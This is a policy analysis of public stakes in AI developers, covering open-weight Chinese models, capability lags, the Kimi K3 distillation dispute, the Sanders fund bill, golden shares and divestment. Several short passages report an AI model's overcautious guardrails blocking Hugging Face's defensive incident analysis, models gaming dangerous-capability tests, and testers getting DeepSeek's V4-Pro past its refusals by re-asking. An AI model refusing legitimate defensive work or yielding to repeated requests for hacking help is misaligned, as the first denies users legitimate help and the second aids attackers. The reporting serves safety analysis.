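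Under border rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission to leave too. According to a Ukrainian summary of that report, Bloomberg also warned that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни*, 2026).

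China wants to keep its technology from the United States, and nothing in these reports suggests that it is trying to make AI development safer. The travel limits would not stop a researcher from leaving a cautious Chinese lab for another Chinese lab that is reckless. They might even keep a researcher from joining a safer lab abroad.

Besides restricting liberty, exit limits would be especially self-defeating in the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American labs at up to 70%. Many of these people came by choice and could move to another country, and the June 2026 directive on Fable 5, which also covered foreign employees, had already given them a reason to consider leaving.

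### When departures spread safety

A researcher who leaves an owned developer takes knowledge of its safety practices as well as its capability methods. Someone who has run dangerous-capability tests for two years knows which tests models can game and which safeguards fail under attack. A rival might need many months to learn this on its own, but it benefits from the hire only if its managers give the researcher enough authority and computing power to apply it.

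Anthropic is the largest example. Its founders came from OpenAI, which later followed Anthropic in publishing a safety policy. But the founders also created another frontier competitor, and an extra team can make disaster more likely in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. It is hard to say whether Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety has outweighed the extra competition.

Researchers who move between developers can also spread mistakes. *Pathways to AGI* argues that frontier labs hire from such a narrow group of people that they share the same assumptions about safety. A technique that every lab learned from the same few experts could fail at all of them for the same reason.

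Still, an owner should not count every safety researcher who leaves as a loss, because some may reduce the risk at rival developers. Suppose the owned developer has a 5% risk of causing a disaster and two rivals each have a 10% risk, all independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 23.0%. If some safety staff move from the owned developer to the rivals and lower each rival's risk to 9%, the overall chance falls as long as the owned developer's risk stays below about 7.1%.

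## Foreign labs and open-weight models

Researchers who change jobs can carry an owned developer's safety practices to a domestic rival. A U.S. public owner has fewer ways to influence a Chinese lab than a domestic one, and it cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. The problems of foreign labs and open weights overlap because the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese labs. The overlap is only partial, since Alibaba has usually kept its largest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of their smaller models.

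### Why these developers are out of reach

An American public fund has no votes in Moonshot AI, Z.ai or DeepSeek, three of the leading Chinese developers. It could in principle buy shares in Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The company was worth $65 billion by mid-July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Half of the shares would cost over $32 billion even if the buying did not push up the price. The Chinese government would also be unlikely to allow such a takeover, since in April it made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, a much smaller company.

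Open weights are a separate obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these abilities, because they all depend on controlling access. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. They may not even need to, since when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

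Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user in June 2026. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3 because it published the model's weights on 27 July. Willison (2026) noted that day that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. K3's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some control over large hosts but none over a criminal group running K3 on its own servers.

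Safeguards on closed models can also lead users to switch to open ones. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, suffered an intrusion in 2026 that began with OpenAI's testing of a frontier model. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but the model's guardrails wrongly classified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This leakage of use was harmless because the work was defensive, but an attacker could make the same switch.

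It would also save the attacker money. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

US policy has not yet closed the gap in the owner's coverage. The White House's voluntary cyber-risk review covers certain closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

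### How far behind they are

How much this matters depends on the capability lag, the time a following group of models takes to reach a level that the leading models reached earlier. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one general index and has a separate index for cyber capabilities. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*, alongside those of the two government institutes.

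| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
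| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is less precise than it looks because the scores of individual models are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score, and GPT-5.5 was released only three days after K2.6. A difference of about a month between two estimates of the lag therefore means little.

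Another method measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score on a single benchmark and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, before K3 came out, this method gave a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

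The likely reason is that developers train on public tests, either on purpose or because the questions end up in their training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. Private tests can also exaggerate the lag, since testers often run open models through outside hosts whose set-up errors lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two other tests.

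AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch's October figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, does not show further narrowing, but the two organisations use different tests.

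All of these figures measure how long ago the leading models first reached the level that the best open models have just reached, so a public owner cannot use them to predict when open models will match today's leaders. AISI makes this point about the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, which open models might take longer to match. K3 had not matched it by July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave K3 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3 did complete the 32-step attack once in ten attempts.

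A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### How much time a delay gains

Suppose the publicly owned developer leads and would reach some dangerous capability today, and its nearest follower lags by g months. The owner then delays its developer by d months.

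If the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's, the capability first appears d or g months late, whichever is shorter. With g = 4 and d = 6, it appears four months late, and the leader reaches it two months after the follower. The last two months of the leader's delay put it behind the follower without postponing the capability any further.

A four-month lead applies only if the owner's standard covers every closed developer near the frontier. If it covers only one, the nearest follower is probably another American company. In Epoch's May data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, and the best models listed from Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within about three points of it, while K2.6 was almost seven points behind. A domestic rival might be only a month behind, in which case a six-month delay at OpenAI alone would delay the frontier by one month. Foreign labs would determine how long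 the frontier could be delayed only once the owner's standard also covered the domestic rivals.

Followers may not be independent, however, since they can learn from the leader's outputs and papers. Let λ be the number of months a follower loses for each month that the leader is delayed. The follower then arrives after g + λd months, and the frontier slips by d or by g + λd, whichever is smaller. With g = 4 and d = 6, the results are:

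| λ | Follower arrives after | Frontier slips by | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | 3.5 months behind |
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 0.25 | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | Half a month behind |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month ahead |
| 1 | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months ahead |

If the leader is g months ahead and followers lose λ months for every month it waits, with λ between 0 and 1, the leader can wait up to g ÷ (1 − λ) months without being overtaken. With a four-month lead, it can wait four months if followers don't slow down at all, and eight if they lose half a month for every month it waits.

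Only the first row involves leakage, because a negative λ means the follower speeds up, perhaps after investors and customers have moved to it.

Unlike a single delay, a permanently slower pace keeps shrinking the leader's lead. If a standard slows the leader by a quarter while an independent follower keeps its speed, the leader loses one month of progress every four months. A four-month lead is gone after 16 months, and the standard then no longer slows the frontier.

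### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is the best recent test of how far followers depend on leaders. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of several rankings at a much lower price than comparable American models. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable 5, but defended open-weight models in general (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) covers both positions). Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations.

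The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the dates did not fit. Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3, and because of its 19-day suspension the public could use it for only about 18 of them. Moonshot would have had to collect many answers in that time, train on them and test the result. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing to K3's training. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

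The timing argument rules out distillation from one model, but older Claude and GPT models had been available for much longer. *Kimi K3*, in Lambert's own newsletter Interconnects, allows for this but argues that distillation from American models made a relatively small contribution at most. Moonshot said that changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into capability. One of those changes, to how the model handles long texts, builds on ideas that academics had developed in public since 2024, so delaying an American company's releases would not have kept those ideas from Moonshot.

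Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, calling the model "somewhat distilled" and probably stronger on benchmarks than in practice. Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. Lambert estimated three to five months.

Neither view fits a λ close to 1, since K3 seems to owe much of its strength to Moonshot's own work. Neither view fits a λ of exactly 0 either. The suspension of Fable 5 is a poor natural experiment in stopping the leader, because it lasted only 19 days and K3 was nearly finished.

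Later events suggest that distillation does matter to Moonshot. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a November Reuters report that the company had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Moonshot would probably not have looked for replacements if distilling the earlier models had been useless. According to the same report, Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was running late.

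Chinese labs may learn a great deal from American models as a group, but they can replace any one of them. A delay at OpenAI alone would do little to slow Moonshot if Google and Meta kept releasing models, so the λ for one owned developer is probably much smaller than the λ for the whole American industry. An owner can also stop rivals from training on its developer's answers without delaying any releases, by finding and banning accounts that collect them. This works poorly if other American companies don't do the same.

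### What slows Chinese labs down

A shortage of computing power probably constrains Chinese labs more than a lack of models to distill from. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The American chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation came at the same time, so nobody can tell from a delayed release which of them slowed the lab more.

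In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, not national totals, and leaves out the computing power that Chinese labs use abroad.

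These labs have built strong models with relatively little computing power. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the general index. Lambert suggests that Chinese labs can put a larger share of their chips into training because they have fewer users to serve. That advantage shrinks as they gain users, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out.

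Lambert also thinks that catching up costs less than finding the next advance. If so, a Chinese lab that caught up with a delayed American leader would then find progress slower and more expensive, because no lab ahead of it would be showing which approaches work. λ would then rise during long delays, and the owned leader would fall behind more slowly than the simple model predicts. Nobody has tested this, since no Chinese lab has yet had to lead for long.

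China's own rules also restrain its labs, though mostly for purposes other than safety. Before offering a model to the public in China, a developer must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration and show that it meets strict content controls. Just Security adds that Chinese officials and academics increasingly worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but that China's safety work lags behind America's. A model that passes a political screening can still help to write an exploit. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

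In the week of K3's release, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. Lambert takes this to mean that Beijing follows the risks closely, sees no serious danger in current models, and would act if that changed. If Lambert is right, a public owner in America can expect Chinese labs to keep publishing weights until Beijing's assessment of the danger changes.

Beijing may soon be better able to act on such an assessment. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies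 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The draft sensibly exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, since no licence could bring K3's weights back. Future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. That might let officials block a dangerous release, but they could also approve nearly everything under a simplified procedure. Either way, Beijing would decide, and an American public owner would have no part in the decision.

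## Golden shares and compelled stakes in every domestic developer

Congress could give a fund votes at every large AI company in the United States, though the fund would still have no vote on what Moonshot publishes. An American developer's closest rivals are usually American too, so these votes would cover the companies most likely to overtake it during a delay. Congress could require companies to hand shares to the state, which is called a compelled equity stake. It could also require a golden share, which carries a veto but little or no claim on profits.

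### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to move half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a public fund would create a compelled stake. He introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 18 June as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reported no cosponsors at the time, and the tracking service BillTrack50 still listed the bill in committee in August. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described it as unlikely to pass in the current Congress, where Republicans hold both majorities. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, but Sanders or another member of Congress can reintroduce the same text.

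Under the bill, a corporation or partnership owes the levy once it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This covers revenue from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Treasury would adjust that threshold every year as training methods improve. If training became 2.5 times as efficient, the gain Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 over K2, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10²⁴.

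The levy would therefore fall on Nvidia and warehouse robot makers as well as frontier developers, and owning half of a robot maker would do very little for frontier safety.

A company with other lines of business would first have to split off its AI business. After this "structural separation", the AI company could not run, own or lend to any other kind of business, belong to a company that has one, or share directors with such a company. Within 90 days, Alphabet would have to separate its models and data centres from search and advertising, and SpaceX would have to part with xAI. The bill does not define when one company "is held by" another, so it is unclear whether Amazon and Google could keep their minority stakes in Anthropic.

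A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three). No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals and contains no rules about testing models. A commission could use all its influence to save jobs, which Sanders stressed when he presented the bill, and leave safety testing unchanged.

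The commission would also place as many representatives on each board as its shares allowed. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the fund's representatives would pursue the five goals even at the company's expense, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill by the American Action Forum, notes that private directors who voted with them would have the same protection. The protection from lawsuits may be the bill's most useful clause for an owner focused on safety, because a director who delays a profitable release to protect outsiders might otherwise be sued.

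### The price of a stake paid in new shares

The company has to pay in newly issued shares. If it has N shares and the state is to own a fraction s of the enlarged total, it must issue sN ÷ (1 − s) new ones:

| State's stake | New shares per 100 existing ones | What a former 10% holding becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 9.9% |
| 5% | 5.26 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 5% |
| 60% | 150 | 4% |

The 5% row matches OpenAI's voluntary offer, and the 60% row shows what a company would owe if it underpaid the levy. The company receives nothing for the new shares, so a 50% levy halves the value of each existing share.

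The fund would get half of every class of shares, including the special stock that some founders use to keep control. At Anthropic, the fund would hold half the votes of the Class A shares, or 24.95% of the general vote. If a second Class F share split the founders' block evenly, the fund would also hold half of that block (25.05%), for a total of 50%. The fund would share the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose four directors only if that power comes with stock.

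After the initial levy, whenever a covered company issued more shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this includes shares for staff.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half public, sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. It is now worth $110 billion, and the fund must still own half, or $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the old private shareholders with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. The old shareholders break even only if the data centre adds $20 billion of value, because they bear the whole $10 billion cost and get half the gain. If the company borrowed the money instead, the fund would share the cost, and they would break even at $10 billion of added value. The bill would therefore push developers towards debt, and a company with heavy interest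 payments is less able to accept a long delay for safety tests.

Staff shares have the same problem. Private shareholders would bear the full cost of an engineer's shares but receive only half of the value the engineer's work added. Developers outside the levy would not have this disadvantage when hiring the same engineer.

The payouts could also lead the commission to oppose caution. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the first yearly payment at more than $1,000 per American, from a payout of 5% of the fund, or $350 billion a year. The fund would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to cover that payout, and Sanders conceded to reporters that many of them make no profit.

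Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, expects that a government in this position would have to sell shares to raise money, perhaps until only a golden share was left. The bill seems to permit sales, but it bars payouts that would require them. Either way, a commission that must pay every household has a reason to want new models on sale soon.

### What half the votes can block

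A shareholder proposal normally needs more than half the votes. With exactly half, the fund could defeat any merger, sale of the main assets or change to the company's charter. The private shareholders could also defeat the fund's proposals, but only if nearly all of them voted, and in listed companies many don't. If the holders of a tenth of the private shares didn't vote in a board election, the fund would have 50 of the 95 votes cast, or 52.6%, and could elect every director on the ballot. In a company with a few determined private investors, the election might end in a tie and leave the old board in place.

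If the fund ends up with four of the eight directors, they can block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a $20 billion computing contract or the appointment of a new chief executive. But they need a fifth vote to adopt a testing programme, hire an outside evaluator or dismiss the current chief executive. If managers may release models without the board's approval, the four directors can't block a release.

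Sanders said he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", and holding half the board seats would roughly provide that. It could also give the public some bargaining power. For example, if four directors refuse to pass a budget until an evaluator gets access, the managers will probably agree, provided they fear a deadlock more than the fund does.

### Developers the bill would miss

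A lab with no revenue owes nothing, even if it has raised as much as Ineffable Intelligence, whose $1.1 billion would not count towards the $200 million threshold because money from selling shares is not receipts. A company could train one of the most capable models in the world on investors' money and stay outside the fund until it had something to sell. This is a bad gap for an owner concerned with safety, because the danger of losing control of a model does not depend on whether anyone has paid for it.

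Developers that give their models away may escape for the same reason. Distributing a large model counts as an AI service under the bill, but a free download brings in no receipts. An American hosting business that earned more than $200 million by selling access to such models would owe half its shares, and the votes from those shares could stop it from serving a dangerous model, but the weights would still be public. A company like Meta would be a harder case if it used its models mainly to sell advertising, because someone would have to decide how much of the advertising revenue came from AI.

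The levy applies to "any corporation" and is not explicitly limited to American ones, but the US government cannot make a company in Beijing or Paris issue shares. It could demand half of a foreign developer's American subsidiary, but that subsidiary might be a sales office with no say over what the parent trains.

If a company worth $4 billion with receipts of $199 million earned another $2 million, it would cross the threshold and its owners would lose $2 billion. To avoid this, they might cap sales, postpone a launch, or sell the company for cash to a developer that had already paid the levy. The bill does block the simplest way around the threshold by adding up the receipts of companies under common control. According to the summary from Sanders's office, businesses that buy more than $25 million of AI products would also have to report the purchases, which would help the tax authorities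 find companies that understate their sales. A levy that rose gradually with receipts would avoid the sudden jump at the threshold.

Companies could also leave through an inversion, a merger that moves a company's legal home abroad while most of its business stays put. Under the bill, a foreign company that takes over an American AI company still counts as American if the American company's former shareholders own more than half of it. It also counts as American if its managers work mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income is there.

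The rule exempts groups with substantial business in the new home country, which the Treasury regulations it refers to define as roughly a quarter of staff, assets and income. A developer that merged with a British company could qualify with 60% of its business in America and 30% in Britain. The fund might still claim half of the American subsidiary, but not half of the parent company that decided what to train.

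The rule also doesn't cover founders who incorporate abroad from the start, or researchers who resign and start again elsewhere. Critics quoted by The Center Square predicted that the bill would drive AI companies offshore. Moving would be hard for most developers, because they depend on American data centres, investors and staff. But the owners of a $100 billion company would have $50 billion at stake, enough to justify a lot of disruption.

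### Golden shares at US Steel, in China and in Europe

In 2025 the Trump administration made a golden share a condition of Nippon Steel's $14.1 billion purchase of U.S. Steel (Paoli 2025). U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, close factories or reincorporate overseas (Fortune 2025). The government can also appoint one independent director, according to S&P Global.

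The company's charter names Donald J. Trump and requires written consent from him or his designee while he is president. Spotlight PA (2025) found that the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. In a November 2025 letter, Trump gave the power to an under secretary of commerce.

In September 2025, months after the government received its golden share, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The White House threatened to use the share, and the company reversed its decision (Transport Topics, 2025). The veto kept an existing plant running because stopping it required the government's consent, but it could not have made U.S. Steel build a new one.

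China has used much smaller stakes. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors, whom the other two can outvote. State funds have bought similar "special management shares" in units of Weibo and Alibaba. The influence of these shares probably comes less from the 1% than from the government's power to punish the companies in many other ways. They are therefore poor evidence of what a 1% stake would achieve in the United States, where companies can challenge the government in court. Anthropic sued the administration for blacklisting it and won in one of two courts.

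European judges have limited what golden shares may do, because a state veto can discourage investors from other EU countries. In 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, which required a minister's advance approval for large share purchases and gave no precise criteria for refusing. On the same day it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The Belgian government could only object afterwards, within a short deadline and to protect energy supply, and a court could review its objection. A veto that depended on one politician's consent would be hard to defend under these rulings, but a veto over releasing a model that had failed a published safety test would have a better chance.

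### Safety decisions a veto could cover

A golden share in an AI developer could require consent before the company:

- released a model above a stated level of capability
- began a training run above a stated size
- published a model's weights
- weakened its safety policy or closed its safety team
- moved its headquarters or its most capable models abroad

A veto may be best suited to the publication of weights, because the company cannot take them back. The veto over safety policies would work as the one at Granite City did. The holder of such a share could have made Anthropic keep its commitment to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. The last item would cover many of the departures that the anti-inversion rule misses.

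But a veto holder can only respond to what a company proposes. If a developer never improves its safeguards, never looks for new kinds of danger and spends nothing on research into controlling its models, the owner has nothing to veto. The owner can partly get around this by attaching conditions to its consent. If it announces that it will veto any release that hasn't had an outside evaluation, the company will arrange one itself. This works only for safety measures tied to something the company wants to do, and only if the owner learns enough about the model to judge the results.

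Golden shares could also cover developers that the Sanders bill misses. A law could require one from any American company that trains a model above the computing threshold, even if it has sold nothing. Founders would have much less reason to leave, because they would keep their profits. Avi-Yonah thinks control is the main advantage of public stakes in AI and criticises the proposal behind the Sanders bill for offering only limited governance rights. Half the votes would give the public more control than that proposal, but a veto written into the charter is clearer and cannot end in a tied election.

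### Whether the levy is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property without just compensation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argued that seizing half of a company's stock would do this, even if the government called it a tax. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay $7 trillion for the shares, which is more than it collects in taxes in a year.

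Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose work inspired the bill, disagree. Their paper *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, so the Constitution does not require taxes to be paid in cash. The precedent answers only part of the objection, because the shells carried no voting rights and Maryland did not claim half of any oyster business. Opponents could also argue that the levy is a property tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states by population. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says only that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law. A 50% levy seems likely to lose in court, and a much smaller one would be easier to defend as an ordinary tax.

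Companies could bring the same claim against a compulsory golden share, since it removes part of the owners' control, but their loss would be smaller. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, warns that even ordinary regulation may count as a taking if it forces developers to publish trade secrets. A voluntary deal avoids the constitutional question, although Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that a company dependent on federal contracts and approvals could bargain on normal terms.

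### One owner for every competitor

The American Action Forum objects that a fund owning half of every AI company would weaken competition among them. It calls such common ownership generally illegal, which overstates the law, since index funds hold shares in most listed competitors. But the economic worry is reasonable, because an owner of two rivals gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other by charging less.

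The three-firm market used earlier to measure leakage illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the fund owns half of each firm and cares only about profit, and managers give equal weight to the wishes of the fund and the private shareholders. Managers then value a dollar of a rival's profit at 50 cents of their own firm's. Output per firm falls from 3 to 2.4, total output falls from 9 to 7.2, and the price rises 60%, from 3 to 4.8.

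Total risk also falls by a fifth, from 9 to 7.2, before anyone has adopted a safety standard. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more precautions when they mind less about losing to one another. The weaker competition that worries antitrust lawyers is therefore partly what an owner concerned with safety would want. But customers would pay higher prices, and a fund that benefits from the higher profits might weaken competition more than safety requires.

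Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law of 1914, forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing companies. The commission could send different people to each board. Enforcers have sometimes argued that this still breaks the law when the directors all represent the same investor, and here the bill would also give them the same five goals. But the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, could not be sued under the antitrust laws, and a commission inside the Treasury might claim the same immunity. Congress could settle the matter in the bill.

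The bill's ban on coordination is a worse problem. It forbids the commission to use its votes at two or more competitors in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same instructions. If the ban were enforced, it could defeat the best reason for owning part of every developer. Requiring a three-month testing period at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once would affect when each released its models, and release dates are surely competitive conduct. A rule that each company give outside evaluators access, without delaying releases, might be allowed.

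As written, the commission could own half of every American frontier developer and still have to set its standards one company at a time, which would allow leakage. An exemption for published safety standards that apply equally to every covered developer would fix this. The exemption would have to exclude prices and customers, or the companies could use the fund to run a cartel.

### Fewer new companies

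The levy would also discourage people from founding AI companies. Suppose investors can put $150 million into a new lab that has a one in ten chance of being worth $2 billion and is otherwise worthless. The expected value is $200 million, so they invest. If the state takes half of any success, the expected value to them falls to $100 million, so they don't invest. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax set by law would at least be predictable, unlike the sudden order that took Fable 5 offline. That might reassure established developers, but it doesn't change the calculation for investors in a new lab.

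Fewer new labs would hurt customers and research, and in robotics and chips there would be almost no safety benefit. At the frontier the tradeoff is less clear, because in the race model fewer teams can make disaster less likely. But that benefit is lost if founders open their labs abroad instead, and a levy that applies only in the United States gives them a good reason to do so.

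## Divestment and owner conditions as influence on other firms

A law compelling AI developers to give a public owner a stake would bind American companies at most, and Congress may never pass it. But a public fund can still choose which shares to buy or sell and what conditions to attach to new investment. It could announce that it won't hold shares in any AI developer that releases models without outside testing. The pressure this puts on a developer depends mostly on who else is willing to own its shares.

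### How a refusal to buy reaches a company

A developer loses no cash when a fund sells the developer's shares on the stock market, because the buyer's money goes to the fund. The sale can put pressure on the developer only through the share price. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $5 a year indefinitely and want a 10% annual return, so it trades at $50. If the fund's selling pushes the price down to $49, anyone who buys at that price can expect to earn 10.2% a year. The higher return attracts other investors, whose buying pushes the price back up.

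Any part of the fall that lasts raises the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer its investors. If the price stayed at $49, the company would have reason to drop a project earning 10.1% that it would previously have funded, and it would then grow more slowly.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how large the lasting effect is. In the model, some investors refuse to hold certain companies, and all the others buy whatever gives them the best return for the risk. The refusal raises the excluded companies' cost of capital, relative to that of other companies, by approximately:

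market risk premium × V × γ ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium, about 6% a year, is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets. V is the excluded companies' share of the stock market, and γ is the share of invested wealth held by investors who refuse to own them. ρ is the correlation between the excluded companies' returns and those of the rest of the market. When ρ is close to 1, the two groups of shares are nearly interchangeable, so other investors will readily swap one for the other.

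Berk and van Binsbergen estimate how much divestment raises the cost of capital for American companies left out of a well-known social index. In their calculation, these companies make up 27% of the market, investors who avoid them hold 2% of wealth, and their returns have a correlation of 0.93 with those of the rest of the market. The estimated increase is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. An excluded company that raised $10 billion would pay about $440,000 a year more for it.

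The size of the fund matters through γ ÷ (1 − γ), the ratio of wealth held by investors who refuse to buy the shares to wealth held by those still willing to. The American stock market was worth about $50 trillion in 2021, so even a $1 trillion fund would have had only 2% of it, and other investors would have had $49 that could replace each dollar it withdrew. The estimate would rise to 10.6 basis points if investors with a third of all wealth refused, and to about 22 if those with half did. Berk and van Binsbergen think the investors who refuse would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined the social index, too little to distinguish from chance.

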